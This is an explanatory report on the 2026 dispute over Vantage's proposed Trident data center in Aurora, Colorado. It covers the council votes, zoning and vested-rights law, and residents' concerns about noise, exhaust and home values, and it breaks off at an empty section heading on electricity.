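# Vantage's Trident data center and its relocation offer to Aurora, Colorado

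## The project, the site and the people who decided

The developer Vantage Data Centers planned to build Trident, a data center campus, beside new neighborhoods in northeast Aurora, Colorado. Vantage offered to look for another site if the city held off on new rules during the search, but Mayor Mike Coffman refused the offer in October 2026. In November, Vantage abandoned the Trident site and the city council passed a moratorium on new data center applications.

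McKenna Harford covered the dispute for Sentinel Colorado, the newspaper of greater Aurora. Harford's *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (2026) includes Coffman's answer. *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026), also by Harford, attributes Vantage's retreat to community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods.

### Hyperscale data centers

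A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Hyperscale data centers are very large ones that serve the biggest cloud and AI companies. Developers usually build several similar data centers on one campus so that the buildings can share an electrical substation, roads and security.

The industry measures a campus by how many megawatts of electricity it can draw, because power tends to run out before floor space does. An 80-acre campus is already under construction in Aurora, near Denver International Airport. The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* gives its planned capacity as more than 177 megawatts, enough to make it one of the largest customers of Xcel Energy, the local utility. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so at full load the campus would use about as much electricity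 as 150,000 homes.

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Evaporative cooling carries the heat away by evaporating water, which then has to be replaced. Each kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates, so a steady 100-megawatt load cooled by evaporation alone would consume more than 900,000 gallons a day. Real sites generally need less, because servers seldom all run at full power and cold outside air can do some of the cooling. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid between the servers and outdoor units, where fans blow the heat off. It uses far less water, but often uses more electricity and makes more fan noise. Aurora's council was aware of this choice by August, when Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban* described a ban on evaporative cooling as one of the possible rules.

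Large data centers also keep backup generators, most of them diesel, to power the servers during an outage. Operators regularly run them as a test, so people living nearby may hear them even in years without an outage.

### Vantage's business

Vantage builds and runs data centers and leases them to technology companies, which install their own servers. Jeff Tench, a Vantage executive vice president, told a US Senate committee that the company was based in Colorado and operated globally, serving leading American technology firms (*Testimony of Jeff Tench*, 2025).

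Vantage Data Centers leases wholesale, which means one customer may take a whole hall or building, while a smaller operator would rent out space by the rack. The developer has to find the land, power and permits, and it can spend heavily before any rent comes in. On its website, Vantage credits its ability to build quickly to a consortium of investors, its access to banking and securitization markets, and a "standardized campus model." With a standard design, Vantage could put up much the same buildings on another site if it moved Trident, but it would need to buy or lease the land, get a new power connection and go through city review again.

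Vantage's first Nevada campus, near Reno, is a 224-megawatt project on 137 acres, and Digitalisation World's *Vantage Data Centers enters Nevada with $3 billion campus investment* puts the cost at nearly $3 billion. In September 2026, shortly before the dispute in Aurora began, the company secured a $2 billion credit facility for early-stage development in North America. In October it reserved more than a gigawatt of transformer manufacturing capacity. Baxtel's *Vantage* page, part of a commercial directory of data centers, lists both deals in its news column. A developer with that much in preparation can withstand losing a site, though a delay to one may disrupt its commitments to a tenant.

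### Trident on paper

Vantage filed the project with the city as "Trident Data Center at Windler", case DA-1707-46. The filing included a site plan, the detailed drawing of buildings, roads and equipment that a developer submits for approval. The directory Baxtel describes two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot at 23001 East 48th Avenue. It lists Xcel Energy as the utility and 2028 as the planned year, and in October 2026 it listed the site plan as still under city review.

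The buildings would have covered only a small part of that land. If both stories are full floors, 860,000 square feet of floor space needs about ten acres of ground, less than a tenth of the lot. Equipment yards, roads, drainage and open ground would have taken up the rest. Where Vantage put the buildings and generators could have mattered to the neighbors almost as much as their size.

The Baxtel directory's *Vantage* entry lists a further 35 acres for a prospective expansion at East 48th Avenue and E-470, the toll highway around the eastern side of the Denver area. The parcel is about half a mile from the first Trident building and brought Vantage's holdings in this part of Aurora to 143 acres.

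The directory does not list Trident's power demand, cooling system, number of backup generators or tenant, which are the facts most arguments about a data center depend on. Power demand can be roughly estimated from two other campuses. The 80-acre Aurora campus has about 2.2 megawatts an acre and Vantage's Nevada campus about 1.6. At those densities, Trident's 108 acres would have between 175 and 240 megawatts. Acreage is a poor guide to power because developers leave very different amounts of land empty, so the true figure could be well outside that range.

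No comparable shortcut exists for water or noise. Two buildings of this size could use a great deal of water or hardly any, depending on the cooling system. During the dispute, Sentinel Colorado's editorial *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026) called for vetted evidence about the specific site so that the city could tell real hazards from speculation.

### The neighborhoods

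The site is in Windler, a large development area in northeast Aurora. When residents began to organize in September, Sentinel Colorado filed Harford's *Aurora neighbors plan to flood City Council Monday* (2026) under Windler and two residential areas, Green Valley Ranch and The Reserve. Green Valley Ranch is a large planned community that began in Denver and has spread east into Aurora. Ray Czaplewski, a resident, told Harford that the project had "blindsided" them.

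The distance between the planned buildings and the nearest house remains unclear. It matters in a dispute about moving a campus away from homes because noise and exhaust both weaken with distance, and "beside" a neighborhood can mean a hundred feet or half a mile.

Opponents formed a nonprofit, Join Unite, to fight the project. Its members were still active after Vantage gave up the site because Microsoft had by then applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet near 56th Avenue and E-470, eight numbered avenues north of Vantage's. Members Tara Miller and Dan Bergander speak for the group in *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026), an article in The Denver Focal, a local news site that does not name its reporters.

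### The mayor and the council

Aurora has ten council members and a mayor. The council makes the city's laws and appoints a city manager, who runs the departments. The mayor votes when the members tie, which happened at the first important vote on data centers.

On August 10 Amy Wiles, who represents Ward II, asked the council for a six-month moratorium while the city wrote development standards. In June she had said in Denver7's *Aurora residents to weigh in on future data center development* that she expected her ward's large amount of open land to attract builders. Denver's council had unanimously approved a one-year moratorium in July. Aurora's members split 5–5 on the Wiles proposal, and the mayor broke the tie against it. The council then passed member Curtis Gardner's resolution to write the standards without a pause. Denver7 reported that members had 35 days to work through the proposed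 regulations, a period that ended in mid-September.

Coffman cast the deciding vote against a moratorium in August. Protests over Trident followed, and he then spent much of the autumn trying to get a moratorium passed. By October 5 he wanted to stop the project despite the risk of a lawsuit from Vantage, according to Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (2026), but he could not do so alone. He called a special meeting on a moratorium and then cancelled it. In Harford's *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (2026), he conceded that he lacked the votes and that the moratorium was unlikely to pass without them.

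When Coffman refused Vantage's offer a few days later, he could speak against a delay and try to rally the council, but he did not have the votes to impose the moratorium that Vantage wanted him to postpone. The council members had the final say on both the moratorium and the new rules.

Denver7's August report notes that Aurora has no authority over the energy effects of data centers, which fall to Xcel and the state's Public Utilities Commission. The council could decide where a data center could be built and how it could use water, but not whether the grid could supply it or who would pay for the new lines.

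### Timeline, August to December 2026

- August 10: The council rejected a six-month moratorium by 6–5 and chose to write standards without one.
- September 28: Residents protested against Trident at a council meeting, the subject of Harford's *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents* (2026).
- October 5: Coffman announced that he would seek to halt the project.
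- October 15: He called a special meeting, as Harford reported in *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium* (2026).
- October 19: He cancelled the meeting for lack of votes.
- October 22: Harford reported Vantage's relocation offer and Coffman's refusal.
- October 26: The council voted down a moratorium again, to cries of "shame" in Harford's *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'* (2026).
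- November 6: Coffman was trying once more, and Vantage's Mark Freeman said the company had not decided to relocate, in Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs* (2026).
- November 10: A ban on tax incentives for data centers had advanced and another attempt at a moratorium had failed, according to Harford's *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push* (2026).
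- November 18: A further moratorium proposal and a rule on relocating Trident were awaiting a vote, and Freeman's denial still stood in Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026).
- November 23: The council passed a moratorium through September 2027, as Harford reported in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026); Vantage had already agreed to move, by The Denver Focal's account.
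- November 24: The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) relayed a report of the withdrawal by the television station 9News.
- December 1: Harford reported that Microsoft was going ahead with its own Aurora data center.
- December 8: The council had unanimously advanced a rule to keep large data centers at least 750 feet from residentially zoned land, with a final vote two weeks off, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Advances 750-Foot Buffer Between Large Data Centers and Homes* (2026).

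## How Aurora approves data centers, and whether new rules could reach Trident

Two data center bills, HB-1030 and SB-102, failed in Colorado's legislature in May 2026, which left the matter to local governments. Denver chose a one-year pause. The Center Square reports that Denver's legislation also set up a working group to examine data centers, though it dates the vote to May rather than July. Aurora's zoning code already allowed data centers in several kinds of district, and Vantage had applied under it.

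Colorado law gives a developer some protection from new rules when it files a site plan, and stronger protection when the city approves it. In October 2026, Baxtel still listed Trident's site plan as under review, so Trident had only the weaker protection.

### Where the zoning code allows data centers

Aurora's code divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. A developer needs only a plan that meets the city's standards for a permitted use, but also needs a public hearing and a specific approval for a conditional use. Sentinel Colorado reported in August that data centers could be built in industrial zones, airport districts and the mixed-use office-industrial zone, and in certain other mixed-use zones as a conditional use. A city guide for large water users covered their water use. They had the same noise limits as other businesses, which varied by zone and time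 of day.

The exact districts are harder to determine. Zoneomics' *Use Regulations*, a commercial site's copy of Aurora's table of uses, has five "permitted" marks and two "conditional" marks in the data center row, but it omits the table's blank cells, so the marks no longer line up with the district names. The newspaper's list accounts for four of the permitted districts, if "industrial" covers both of the city's industrial zones. The City of Aurora's *planning commission meeting vote summary* (2022) treats a data center as permitted in a fifth, Mixed-Use Airport. The order of the marks is consistent with these five districts and places the two conditional ones among the remaining mixed-use zones.

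Conflict with neighbors is easiest to foresee in the Mixed-Use Airport district, which allows both data centers and homes, so a data center next to houses would need no zoning exception. City of Aurora's *Mixed-Use -- Airport (MU-A)* describes the district as intended for master-planned developments that take advantage of Denver International Airport. The homes allowed there are detached houses, attached houses and low- to medium-density apartments. The separate Airport District has a narrower purpose. City of Aurora's *Airport District (AD)* lists its expected uses as light manufacturing, distribution, research campuses and other commerce.

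The 2022 record concerns a site close to Trident, 716 vacant acres along E-470 near 56th Avenue, zoned partly Mixed-Use Airport and partly Airport District. The landowner asked to change an approved master plan to fit in a data center. The change moved a planned street and the boundaries of some planning areas but required no rezoning. Microsoft later applied to build near the same junction.

It remains unclear which zoning district covers the Trident site, though the district would have determined how much say the public had. Vantage could go straight to site plan review if data centers were a permitted use there, but had to persuade a commission at a public hearing if they were a conditional use. Some large developments in Aurora also have their own planned-development zoning, in which the approved master plan lists the allowed uses.

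### Who decides

Under Aurora's *Zoning and Subdivision Procedures*, the city's Planning Director first checks that an application is complete and has ten days to tell the developer what is missing. Within ten days of receiving the application, the city also mails a notice to the owners of abutting land and to registered neighborhood groups within a mile. A homeowner a few streets away, in a new subdivision without a registered group, would get no letter. That may be one reason a project of Trident's size could surprise people who lived near it.

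For some types of application, the city must hold a neighborhood meeting if a registered group asks for one, the city has received significant comments, or the Director expects controversy. The developer must present the size, height and layout of the buildings at the meeting. Detailed engineering is not required yet, so residents may not get firm figures for noise or power.

After that, the route depends on what the developer needs:

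| Approval | When a developer needs it | Who decides | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master plan | The land will be built in phases or needs new streets or regional infrastructure | Planning and Zoning Commission | Yes |
| Conditional use | The district allows data centers only conditionally | Planning and Zoning Commission | Yes |
| Site plan without major adjustments | The district permits data centers and the plan needs no large departure from the standards | Planning Director | Only if the developer asks for vested rights |
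| Site plan with major adjustments | The district permits data centers but the plan departs from a standard by more than the Director can waive | Planning and Zoning Commission | Yes |

The council appoints the commission's seven unpaid members for three-year terms. To approve a conditional use, the commission must find that the project's size, scale, traffic and hours are compatible with existing and planned uses nearby, that it will not change the area's predominant character, and that the developer has reduced any harm to the surroundings as far as practicable. Those criteria would have given Trident's neighbors many grounds for objecting.

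The Director's review of an ordinary site plan is much narrower. The Director compares the plan with the city's standards, any master plan and any earlier conditions on the land, and cannot refuse it because neighbors oppose it. The Director may refer an unusually complex or potentially harmful project to the commission, which would give residents a hearing, but the commission must apply the same criteria.

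Under the code, the commission decides on conditional uses, although Sentinel Colorado reported that the council makes the ultimate decision. The developer or the owner of adjacent land can appeal the commission's decision to the council within ten days, or a council member can move to "call up" the decision before it takes effect. If the motion passes, the council can approve, change or reverse the decision, or send it back. The same applies to site plans, so the council could have made the final decision on Trident even if the Director had approved it.

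But council members hearing such a case must apply the code as it stands. They have much more freedom when they vote on a new ordinance, which is why Trident's opponents put so much effort into a moratorium and new rules. An ordinary change to the text of the zoning code takes time, however, because the Director reviews it, the commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council holds its own hearing before voting.

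It is not known whether Vantage had asked for major adjustments or needed a conditional use, so it is unclear whether the Director or the commission would have made the first decision on Trident.

### The votes of August 10

The council considered two competing resolutions on August 10. Amy Wiles proposed that the city stop accepting new development applications for data centers while it wrote rules. Her resolution also called for limits on where data centers could go. To protect neighborhoods, it called for landscaped buffers, special or conditional use permits, and setbacks, which are minimum distances between a building and a property line or a neighboring use.

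The two rules named in Curtis Gardner's alternative were a ban on evaporative cooling and a requirement for setbacks and landscaped buffers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. City Manager Jason Batchelor could recommend others within 35 days.

Sentinel Colorado reported that Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson voted against the Wiles resolution, and that Coffman's tie-breaking vote made it 6–5. The other five members, Wiles, Alison Coombs, Gianina Horton, Alli Jackson and Ruben Medina, must have voted for it. Gardner's resolution then passed 7–4, with Coombs, Jackson, Medina and Wiles opposed. The seven votes in favor must have included Coffman's, and Horton must have been the only member who supported both resolutions.

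Coffman said he preferred the narrower resolution because of its 30-day timeline. Other opponents of the Wiles resolution worried about driving away business. Batchelor told the council that data centers had brought in more than $24 million in revenue, although the report gives no period for that figure. Wiles described her proposal as a request "to get things right before we get too far down the road." The residents who spoke favored her broader rules.

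News reports disagree about how long the rejected pause would have lasted. Denver7 and The Center Square described it as a six-month moratorium. Sentinel Colorado reported that the pause in the Wiles resolution was indefinite, and that a separate six-month plan was removed from the agenda at the start of the meeting. Sentinel Colorado's version is more likely to be right because it explains where the six-month figure came from and why some residents praised a six-month moratorium that evening. It also fits Coffman's reasoning, since a promise of rules within about a month is most attractive when the alternative is a pause with no end date. This remains unconfirmed without the text of the resolution or the city's minutes.

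The newspaper reported that the Wiles resolution "also prohibited closed loop cooling," which is almost certainly a mistake for evaporative cooling. The word "also" refers to Gardner's ban, which was on evaporative systems. Supporters of stricter rules wanted to save water, and a ban on closed-loop systems would have pushed developers toward the cooling method that uses the most water.

Gardner's resolution would cover future data centers and exempt those already in the development process. At a town hall in June, the city counted five data centers in development and nine established ones. It is not clear whether Trident was one of the five. If it was, the rules the council promised in August to write would not apply to Trident, which residents soon began protesting.

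### The draft rules in August and September

The work took longer than 35 days. A few weeks after the vote, the council was preparing to vote separately on the cooling ban, while other rules needed more discussion. Batchelor expected a final vote in late September or early October, according to Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations*.

Council members disagreed about whether the rules should depend on a data center's size. Coffman argued for "different standards for different sizes." A single standard can be a poor fit for a city with nine existing data centers, because a rule strict enough for a hyperscale campus may be excessive for a small server hall. Horton wanted the city to examine noise more closely and accepted that this might be costly.

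Wiles wanted more than the draft offered. She told The Center Square that she supported larger setbacks from neighborhoods, public reporting of energy and water use, and a cost-benefit analysis that would compare a project's economic benefits with the water, energy and infrastructure it needed. She thought Aurora had plenty of industrial and warehouse land, so developers did not need to build next to neighborhoods. Still, she expected the majority to favor large businesses.

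Some residents rejected the compromise on cooling. Jeffrey McFarland told Denver7 that even a closed system holds water and might leak, and he opposed any data center during a drought.

The rule on distance from homes still needed its final vote in December, behind Batchelor's schedule. In the meantime, the old code stayed in force, and any developer with an application ready could file under it.

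### What Colorado law protects

Vested rights legally protect a developer from rules that a government adopts after a certain point in the approval process. Without them, a developer could spend heavily after an approval and lose that money if the rules changed. Colorado's vested rights statute, which begins at section 24-68-101 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, provides one protection that starts when a developer files an application and another that starts at approval.

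Under *C.R.S. Section 24-68-102.5*, a state law that Public.Law reproduces online, a local government has to judge an application for a "site specific development plan" only by the laws and regulations in effect when the developer submitted it. Aurora's code puts site plans and final plats (maps that divide land into lots) in this category. A rule passed a week after filing would normally not apply to that application.

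The one exception allows a local government to adopt a new rule "when necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety" and enforce it against pending applications. The section does not define "immediate" or specify what evidence a council needs.

Approval brings the stronger protection. Under *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*, as published by Public.Law, a property right vests when the local government approves the plan, with or without conditions, after notice and a public hearing. The right stays with the land, so a buyer would acquire it. Zoning alone creates no vested right, so a company that buys land zoned for data centers has no guarantee that the zoning will stay the same. Opponents can still challenge an approval in court, or by referendum where the law allows one.

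The City of Aurora also requires the developer to request vesting in writing when applying. The right then lasts five years. Without an approved plan, a developer can still gain a vested right by taking substantial steps in reliance on a lawful building permit, but that comes much later in a project.

Once a right has vested, the city cannot use a zoning change or a moratorium to block or delay the project, and neither can voters through a ballot initiative. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105* has three exceptions:

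- The landowner consents.
- Someone discovers a serious hazard on or near the land that nobody could reasonably have found before the approval.
- The government compensates the landowner.

Compensation covers the developer's costs after approval, including site preparation, financing fees and consultants, with interest, but not any fall in the value of the land. For a data center, the sum could still become very large within months, because the developer may begin clearing the site and borrowing soon after approval. The city therefore had a financial reason to settle its rules before Trident was approved.

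General rules that cover all property, such as building, fire and electrical codes, apply even to a project with vested rights. A stricter noise limit for every business in Aurora might therefore apply to an approved data center, but a limit for data centers alone probably would not. These noise examples are inferences from the statute's wording, which a court might read differently.

Aurora might also have argued that its own ordinances take priority. Colorado's constitution gives some cities "home rule," which lets them override state law on certain local matters. Aurora uses that power in the section of its code on removing land from the city, which expressly replaces the state's rules. The section on vested rights has no such language and largely follows the state statute, so a home-rule argument against Vantage would have started from a weak position.

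### Trident with its application pending

The following three cases are legal inference: they apply the wording of the statute and the city code to the known facts.

As far as is known, Vantage had no approval for Trident in October and no vested right in the project. But because Vantage had filed its application, the city would have had to judge Trident by the code in force on the filing date. A later ban on evaporative cooling or a later 750-foot setback would not normally have applied, even if the council had dropped the exemption it promised in August.

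The city could still have refused Trident under the old code if the plan had failed to meet a standard, or if the commission had found the project incompatible with its surroundings at a conditional use hearing. The city could also have asked Vantage to make changes, and the company might have agreed to some of them if it wanted to build elsewhere in Aurora.

To apply new rules to Trident against Vantage's wishes, the council would probably have needed the health and safety exception. The drought would have been its best argument if Vantage had planned to use evaporative cooling, but nothing is publicly known about the cooling system. Noise and diesel exhaust could also have supported a finding of danger. The council would have had difficulty showing that the danger was "immediate", because Trident was planned for 2028 and the city had time to deal with most hazards through ordinary conditions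 and permits. The council had also voted down a pause in August and again in late October, and Vantage's lawyers could have cited those votes to argue that the danger was not urgent.

It is also unclear whether Aurora could have used a moratorium to delay Vantage's application. The statute's section on vested rights explicitly bars moratoriums, but its section on pending applications does not mention them. The city could have argued that a pause only postponed its decision and left the old standards in place. Vantage could have replied that a pause is a new regulation, and that the statute allows only the old ones to govern its application. The wording of the section on pending applications somewhat favors Vantage, because it covers the approval or denial of a plan as well as the application. But the section sets no deadline for a decision, so a short delay would have been easier to defend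 than a long one.

If the city had stopped reviewing the application, Vantage would most likely have asked a court to order the review to continue under the old code. Vantage could not have received compensation under the statute, which covers only costs incurred after an approval. It might have tried other claims for its losses, but those would have been less certain to succeed.

### Trident at a new site

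Vantage would have lost its protection from new rules if it had moved the campus within Aurora. The application it filed was for 23001 East 48th Avenue, and a plan for other land would have required a new application with a new filing date. Approval would not have changed this, because a conditional use approval is valid only for the location in the application, and a vested right stays with the property.

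Vantage's request for a 90-day delay had a clear legal purpose, because the rules in force when an application is filed are the ones that apply to it. If the council adopted new standards while the company was looking for land, the new campus would have to meet them, and under a moratorium the city might not accept an application for the new site at all. With a delay, Vantage could have tried to find a site and file there under the old code, even if approval came after the 90 days.

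Ninety days is a short time to find land, secure power and prepare a site plan, even with a standard building design. The company may also have mainly wanted to avoid a moratorium, and been willing to accept stricter rules on a site farther from homes.

The council could have separated those aims by writing a rule for relocation, for example one that exempted a relocated Trident from the moratorium but required it to meet the new setback. Vantage could also have left Aurora, in which case the city's rules would no longer have applied.

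Vantage could have kept the original application open while it searched, which would have preserved its protection at East 48th Avenue and given it something to bargain with. An offer to look elsewhere was therefore worth much less to residents than a withdrawal.

### A new applicant

A developer with no application on file has almost no protection. Owning land in a district that permits data centers, or having paid for engineering studies, does not create a vested right. A moratorium can keep the developer from filing, and it will then have to meet the rules in force when the moratorium ends. A council can therefore restrict future data centers with little risk under this statute.

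Microsoft's application shows how much depends on the filing date. The company submitted it in October and revised it on November 20, according to The Denver Focal. The city's review cycle started on November 23, hours before the council passed its moratorium, and residents found the timing suspicious. The October submission probably matters more than the start of the review, because the statute refers to when an application "is submitted," not when a city begins reviewing it. Microsoft also filed a subdivision plat in October, and a final plat is one of the plans that can carry vested rights in Aurora.

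Opponents could argue that the November revision date should count if the October filing was seriously incomplete or if Microsoft replaced most of it. Even then, the application would have come before the moratorium, though only by three days.

The new rules could still apply to later buildings. The application is for about 385,000 square feet, but The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026) describes a 1.5-million-square-foot facility, so Microsoft may plan to build in phases. Under Aurora's code, developers apply for each phase separately. Any building that Microsoft had not included in an application by November 23 would probably have to wait for the moratorium to end and then follow the new rules. Dan Bergander of Join Unite asked whether the application was for the first of five buildings, and the answer could determine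 how much of the site the new rules cover.

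## What residents feared and what moving the campus would change

Vantage had already filed its application, so Trident's neighbors could not count on new rules to stop the data center, and they took their case to the elected council. On the afternoon of September 28, Harford reported that they planned to "flood" that evening's meeting.

### The protest of September 28

The opposition came from Windler, Green Valley Ranch and The Reserve. The City of Aurora's *Planning and Economic Development meeting minutes* (2022) list Windler at 840 acres with 5,000 planned homes, which would house about 13,000 people at the household size in the city's growth forecast. Harford reported that one speaker told council members that they too would retire one day, and hoped they would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials." Green Valley has some senior housing, according to the city's minutes,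 so some protesters may have bought homes there to retire in.

It is unclear how residents first heard of Trident, but the narrow reach of the city's mailed notices may help explain why some felt "blindsided." Residents could also have followed the summer's debate about data centers without learning of this one. Amy Wiles held a town hall on data centers, but neither Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026) nor Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora considers targeted regulations for new data centers amidst growing concerns* mentioned Trident in reporting on it. Residents at the town hall learned that Aurora prohibits data centers in residential zones. That could easily reassure a homebuyer, although the rule does not cover nonresidential land across the street.

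The turnout on September 28 and the speakers' exact demands also remain unclear. Tara Miller of Join Unite, the residents' group, later told The Denver Focal that Vantage's decision to move was "wonderful," so a different location was enough for at least some opponents. Others wanted no data center anywhere. A new site would not have addressed the objection of Paige Dayton, a 20-year-old at Wiles's town hall, who worried about young people losing work to AI and told Axios that AI could not expand without these buildings.

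It is unclear how Vantage replied that evening, or whether anyone spoke for the project. Makenna Green, a resident, told Denver7 in August that she supported a more measured approach to data centers, which is far from supporting Trident. The city manager, Xcel Energy and QTS, which runs Aurora's largest data center, made most of the public case for data centers.

### Noise

Most of a data center's noise comes from cooling fans, which run day and night. Transformers add a low hum. Backup generators are louder but normally run only during tests and outages.

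Residents elsewhere have complained about all of these. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026) describes homeowners in West Jordan, Utah, who struggle with a constant hum and generator noise. In Aurora, Illinois, dozens of families live near a data center run by CyrusOne. CBS News' *Aurora City Council to possibly place strict regulations on new data centers* quotes one speaker who told the city council, "You cannot only hear it, but you can feel it."

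Vantage has faced the same complaint in Sterling, Virginia, where a resident lives with a constant hum from its VA2 data center, according to the D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*. That case may be a poor guide to Trident. Development Docket's *Sterling, Va. residents press Loudoun County over gas-turbine data center* (2026) reports that a Vantage site in Sterling, probably VA2, runs around the clock on eight natural-gas turbines until it is connected to the grid. Baxtel lists Xcel as Trident's utility, so Trident would normally have needed its generators only for backup.

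Distance reduces noise in a predictable way. Sound from a compact source spreads over a larger area as it travels, and its level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The formula is:

reduction in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(new distance ÷ old distance)

Moving a noise source from 500 feet to a mile away, 10.56 times as far, cuts the sound level by about 20 decibels. People tend to hear each drop of 10 decibels as a halving of loudness, so the source would sound roughly a quarter as loud. The distances and the table's starting level of 60 decibels at 500 feet are illustrative and do not come from Vantage's plans.

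| Distance from the source | Reduction from 500 feet | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0 dB | 60 dB |
| 750 feet | 3.5 dB | 56.5 dB |
| 1,000 feet | 6 dB | 54 dB |
| Half a mile | 14.5 dB | 45.5 dB |
| One mile | 20.5 dB | 39.5 dB |

The 750-foot buffer that the council advanced in December would make the noise only 3.5 decibels quieter than it would be at 500 feet, a difference many people would barely notice.

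Noise from a real campus would not follow the formula exactly. If Trident's 108-acre lot were square, each side would measure about 2,170 feet, and the fans might stretch across much of it. Close to a long row of fans, noise falls by closer to 3 decibels than 6 each time the distance doubles, so moving from 500 feet to a mile away would probably reduce it by less than 20 decibels. A ridge that blocks the view of the equipment also blocks some of the sound. On clear, still nights, warm air often sits above cooler air near the ground and bends sound back down, so noise can carry farthest while people are trying to sleep.

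Low-frequency hum is the hardest part of the noise to estimate. Over a mile, air absorbs much of a high-pitched whine but little of a hum. Transformers in the United States typically hum at 120 hertz, with a wavelength of about nine feet, which lets the sound bend around barriers and pass through house walls more easily than higher-pitched sounds do.

Colorado's legal limits may also miss low-frequency noise. State law sets them in A-weighted decibels, a scale that gives less weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that this scale under-reports low-frequency data center noise by more than 10 decibels. A data center could therefore meet the limit and still keep people awake. Weld County, north of Aurora, has added a limit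 of 65 decibels on the C-weighted scale, which gives more weight to low frequencies, but the memo says it is unclear whether 65 is the right number.

One complaint in New Jersey came from well beyond any setback Aurora considered. Michael Gentile, who lives about half a mile from a data center in Vineland, said in WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center* that the facility was driving him "crazy" and that his wife could not sleep. Charles-Antoine Beyney, chief executive of the operator DataOne, replied that residents were overstating the problem and that data centers do less environmental harm than other facilities. He also told WHYY that DataOne had bought most of the homes within a few hundred feet to house its employees. One household's experience cannot establish a safe distance, but it gives reason to doubt that half a mile is always enough.

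Aurora responded to the noise objection by saying that data centers have to meet the same limits as other businesses. City Manager Jason Batchelor said the city checks noise levels when someone complains, by which time the building is already running. A single test may not be enough either. A planning document from the City of Aurora, Illinois, proposes further sound tests at later permits because operators may add equipment as their halls fill up, after the city has cleared the building for use.

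Vantage could have cut the noise without leaving the site. In Colorado Springs, the developer Raeden proposed an AI data center called Project Taurus next to a neighborhood. The Gazette's *Second community meeting sparks heated response to data center* reports that more than 500 residents came to a heated meeting. Raeden then added a 30-foot wall and moved the backup generators, but a critic quoted in Pikes Peak Bulletin's *CO Springs Planning Commissioners reject activists’ attempt to stop data center* still objects to a use "only 358 feet from someone's backyard." Trident's lot had room for a larger layout change. Moving a generator from 500 to 2,000 feet from the nearest home would reduce its noise there by 12 decibels, more than half the reduction from moving it one mile away.

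### Generator exhaust

Diesel generators give off nitrogen oxides and fine soot, which can harm the lungs and heart. Wind dilutes the exhaust as it travels, so people next to a generator yard breathe much more of it than people a mile away. Their exposure also depends on the number of generators, the height of the stacks, the prevailing wind and the hours of use, none of which is public for Trident.

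Michael Grassmick, a vice president at QTS, told Wiles's town hall that his company must report every use of its generators to the state's Air Quality Control Commission, which also limits how often and how long they can run. Those limits reduce total yearly emissions, but the air near the fence could still be poor when an operator tests several generators at once.

Air measurements at the edge of an operating data center would be the best evidence of the likely harm from Trident's generators. A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that Colorado require continuous monitoring at data centers of 10 megawatts or more within three miles of homes, schools or farmland. The state already monitors oil and gas sites this way. The memo gives no measured pollutant concentrations for a Colorado data center, so the likely harm is uncertain.

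A site farther from homes would reduce the neighbors' exposure. It would do little to lower the region's ozone, because nitrogen oxides help form ozone across the whole metropolitan area.

The risk would have been greater if Vantage had generated its own power with turbines, as it did in Sterling, Virginia. Vantage could install them there because Loudoun County's definition of a data center included "associated utility infrastructure." There is no sign that the company planned turbines for Trident, but a long wait for an Xcel connection would have given it a reason to consider them.

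The Federation of American Scientists also warns that data centers heat their surroundings day and night. A campus drawing 200 megawatts releases about 200 megawatts of heat. How much that would warm a nearby street is unclear, though this effect, too, would weaken with distance. The memo recommends placing thermometers upwind and downwind to measure it.

### Home values and views

Homebuyers offer less if they expect noise or an ugly view next door, and the current owner bears the loss even if the buyers turn out to be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists cites polling in which seven in ten Americans oppose data center construction, so prices near a site could fall before the data center starts operating.

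The builder Century Communities priced homes in one part of Windler at $475,000 to $650,000, according to the Homes.com listing *Windler*. A hypothetical 5 percent drop in value would cost an owner there about $24,000 to $33,000. The effect near Trident is unknown and could be zero. An economist would measure it by comparing sale prices near the site with prices a few miles away, before and after the project became public. The result would be uncertain in Windler because builders are still selling new homes there and can shift prices by offering discounts.

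If the zoning allowed a warehouse on Trident's site, neighbors might have had truck traffic instead of a hum, and their homes might have lost some value anyway. Beyney's claim that data centers do less harm than other facilities is more persuasive when Trident is compared with a warehouse than with the open field that residents could see.

Trident's two-story buildings would look much smaller from farther away. Their planned height is unclear, and data center stories are usually much taller than those of a house. If the buildings were 70 feet high, they would rise about 8 degrees above the horizon from 500 feet away, roughly four times the width of a thumb held at arm's length. From a mile away they would rise less than 1 degree, though people could still see them across open plains, along with their lights at night.

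Relocation would have protected owners in Windler but could have moved the loss to owners elsewhere, unless Vantage found land away from homes. The city's 2022 minutes list 13,820 acres of proposed industrial development, which supports Wiles's view that Aurora had plenty of industrial land. They do not show how much of that land was for sale or near a strong enough power line.

### Electricity

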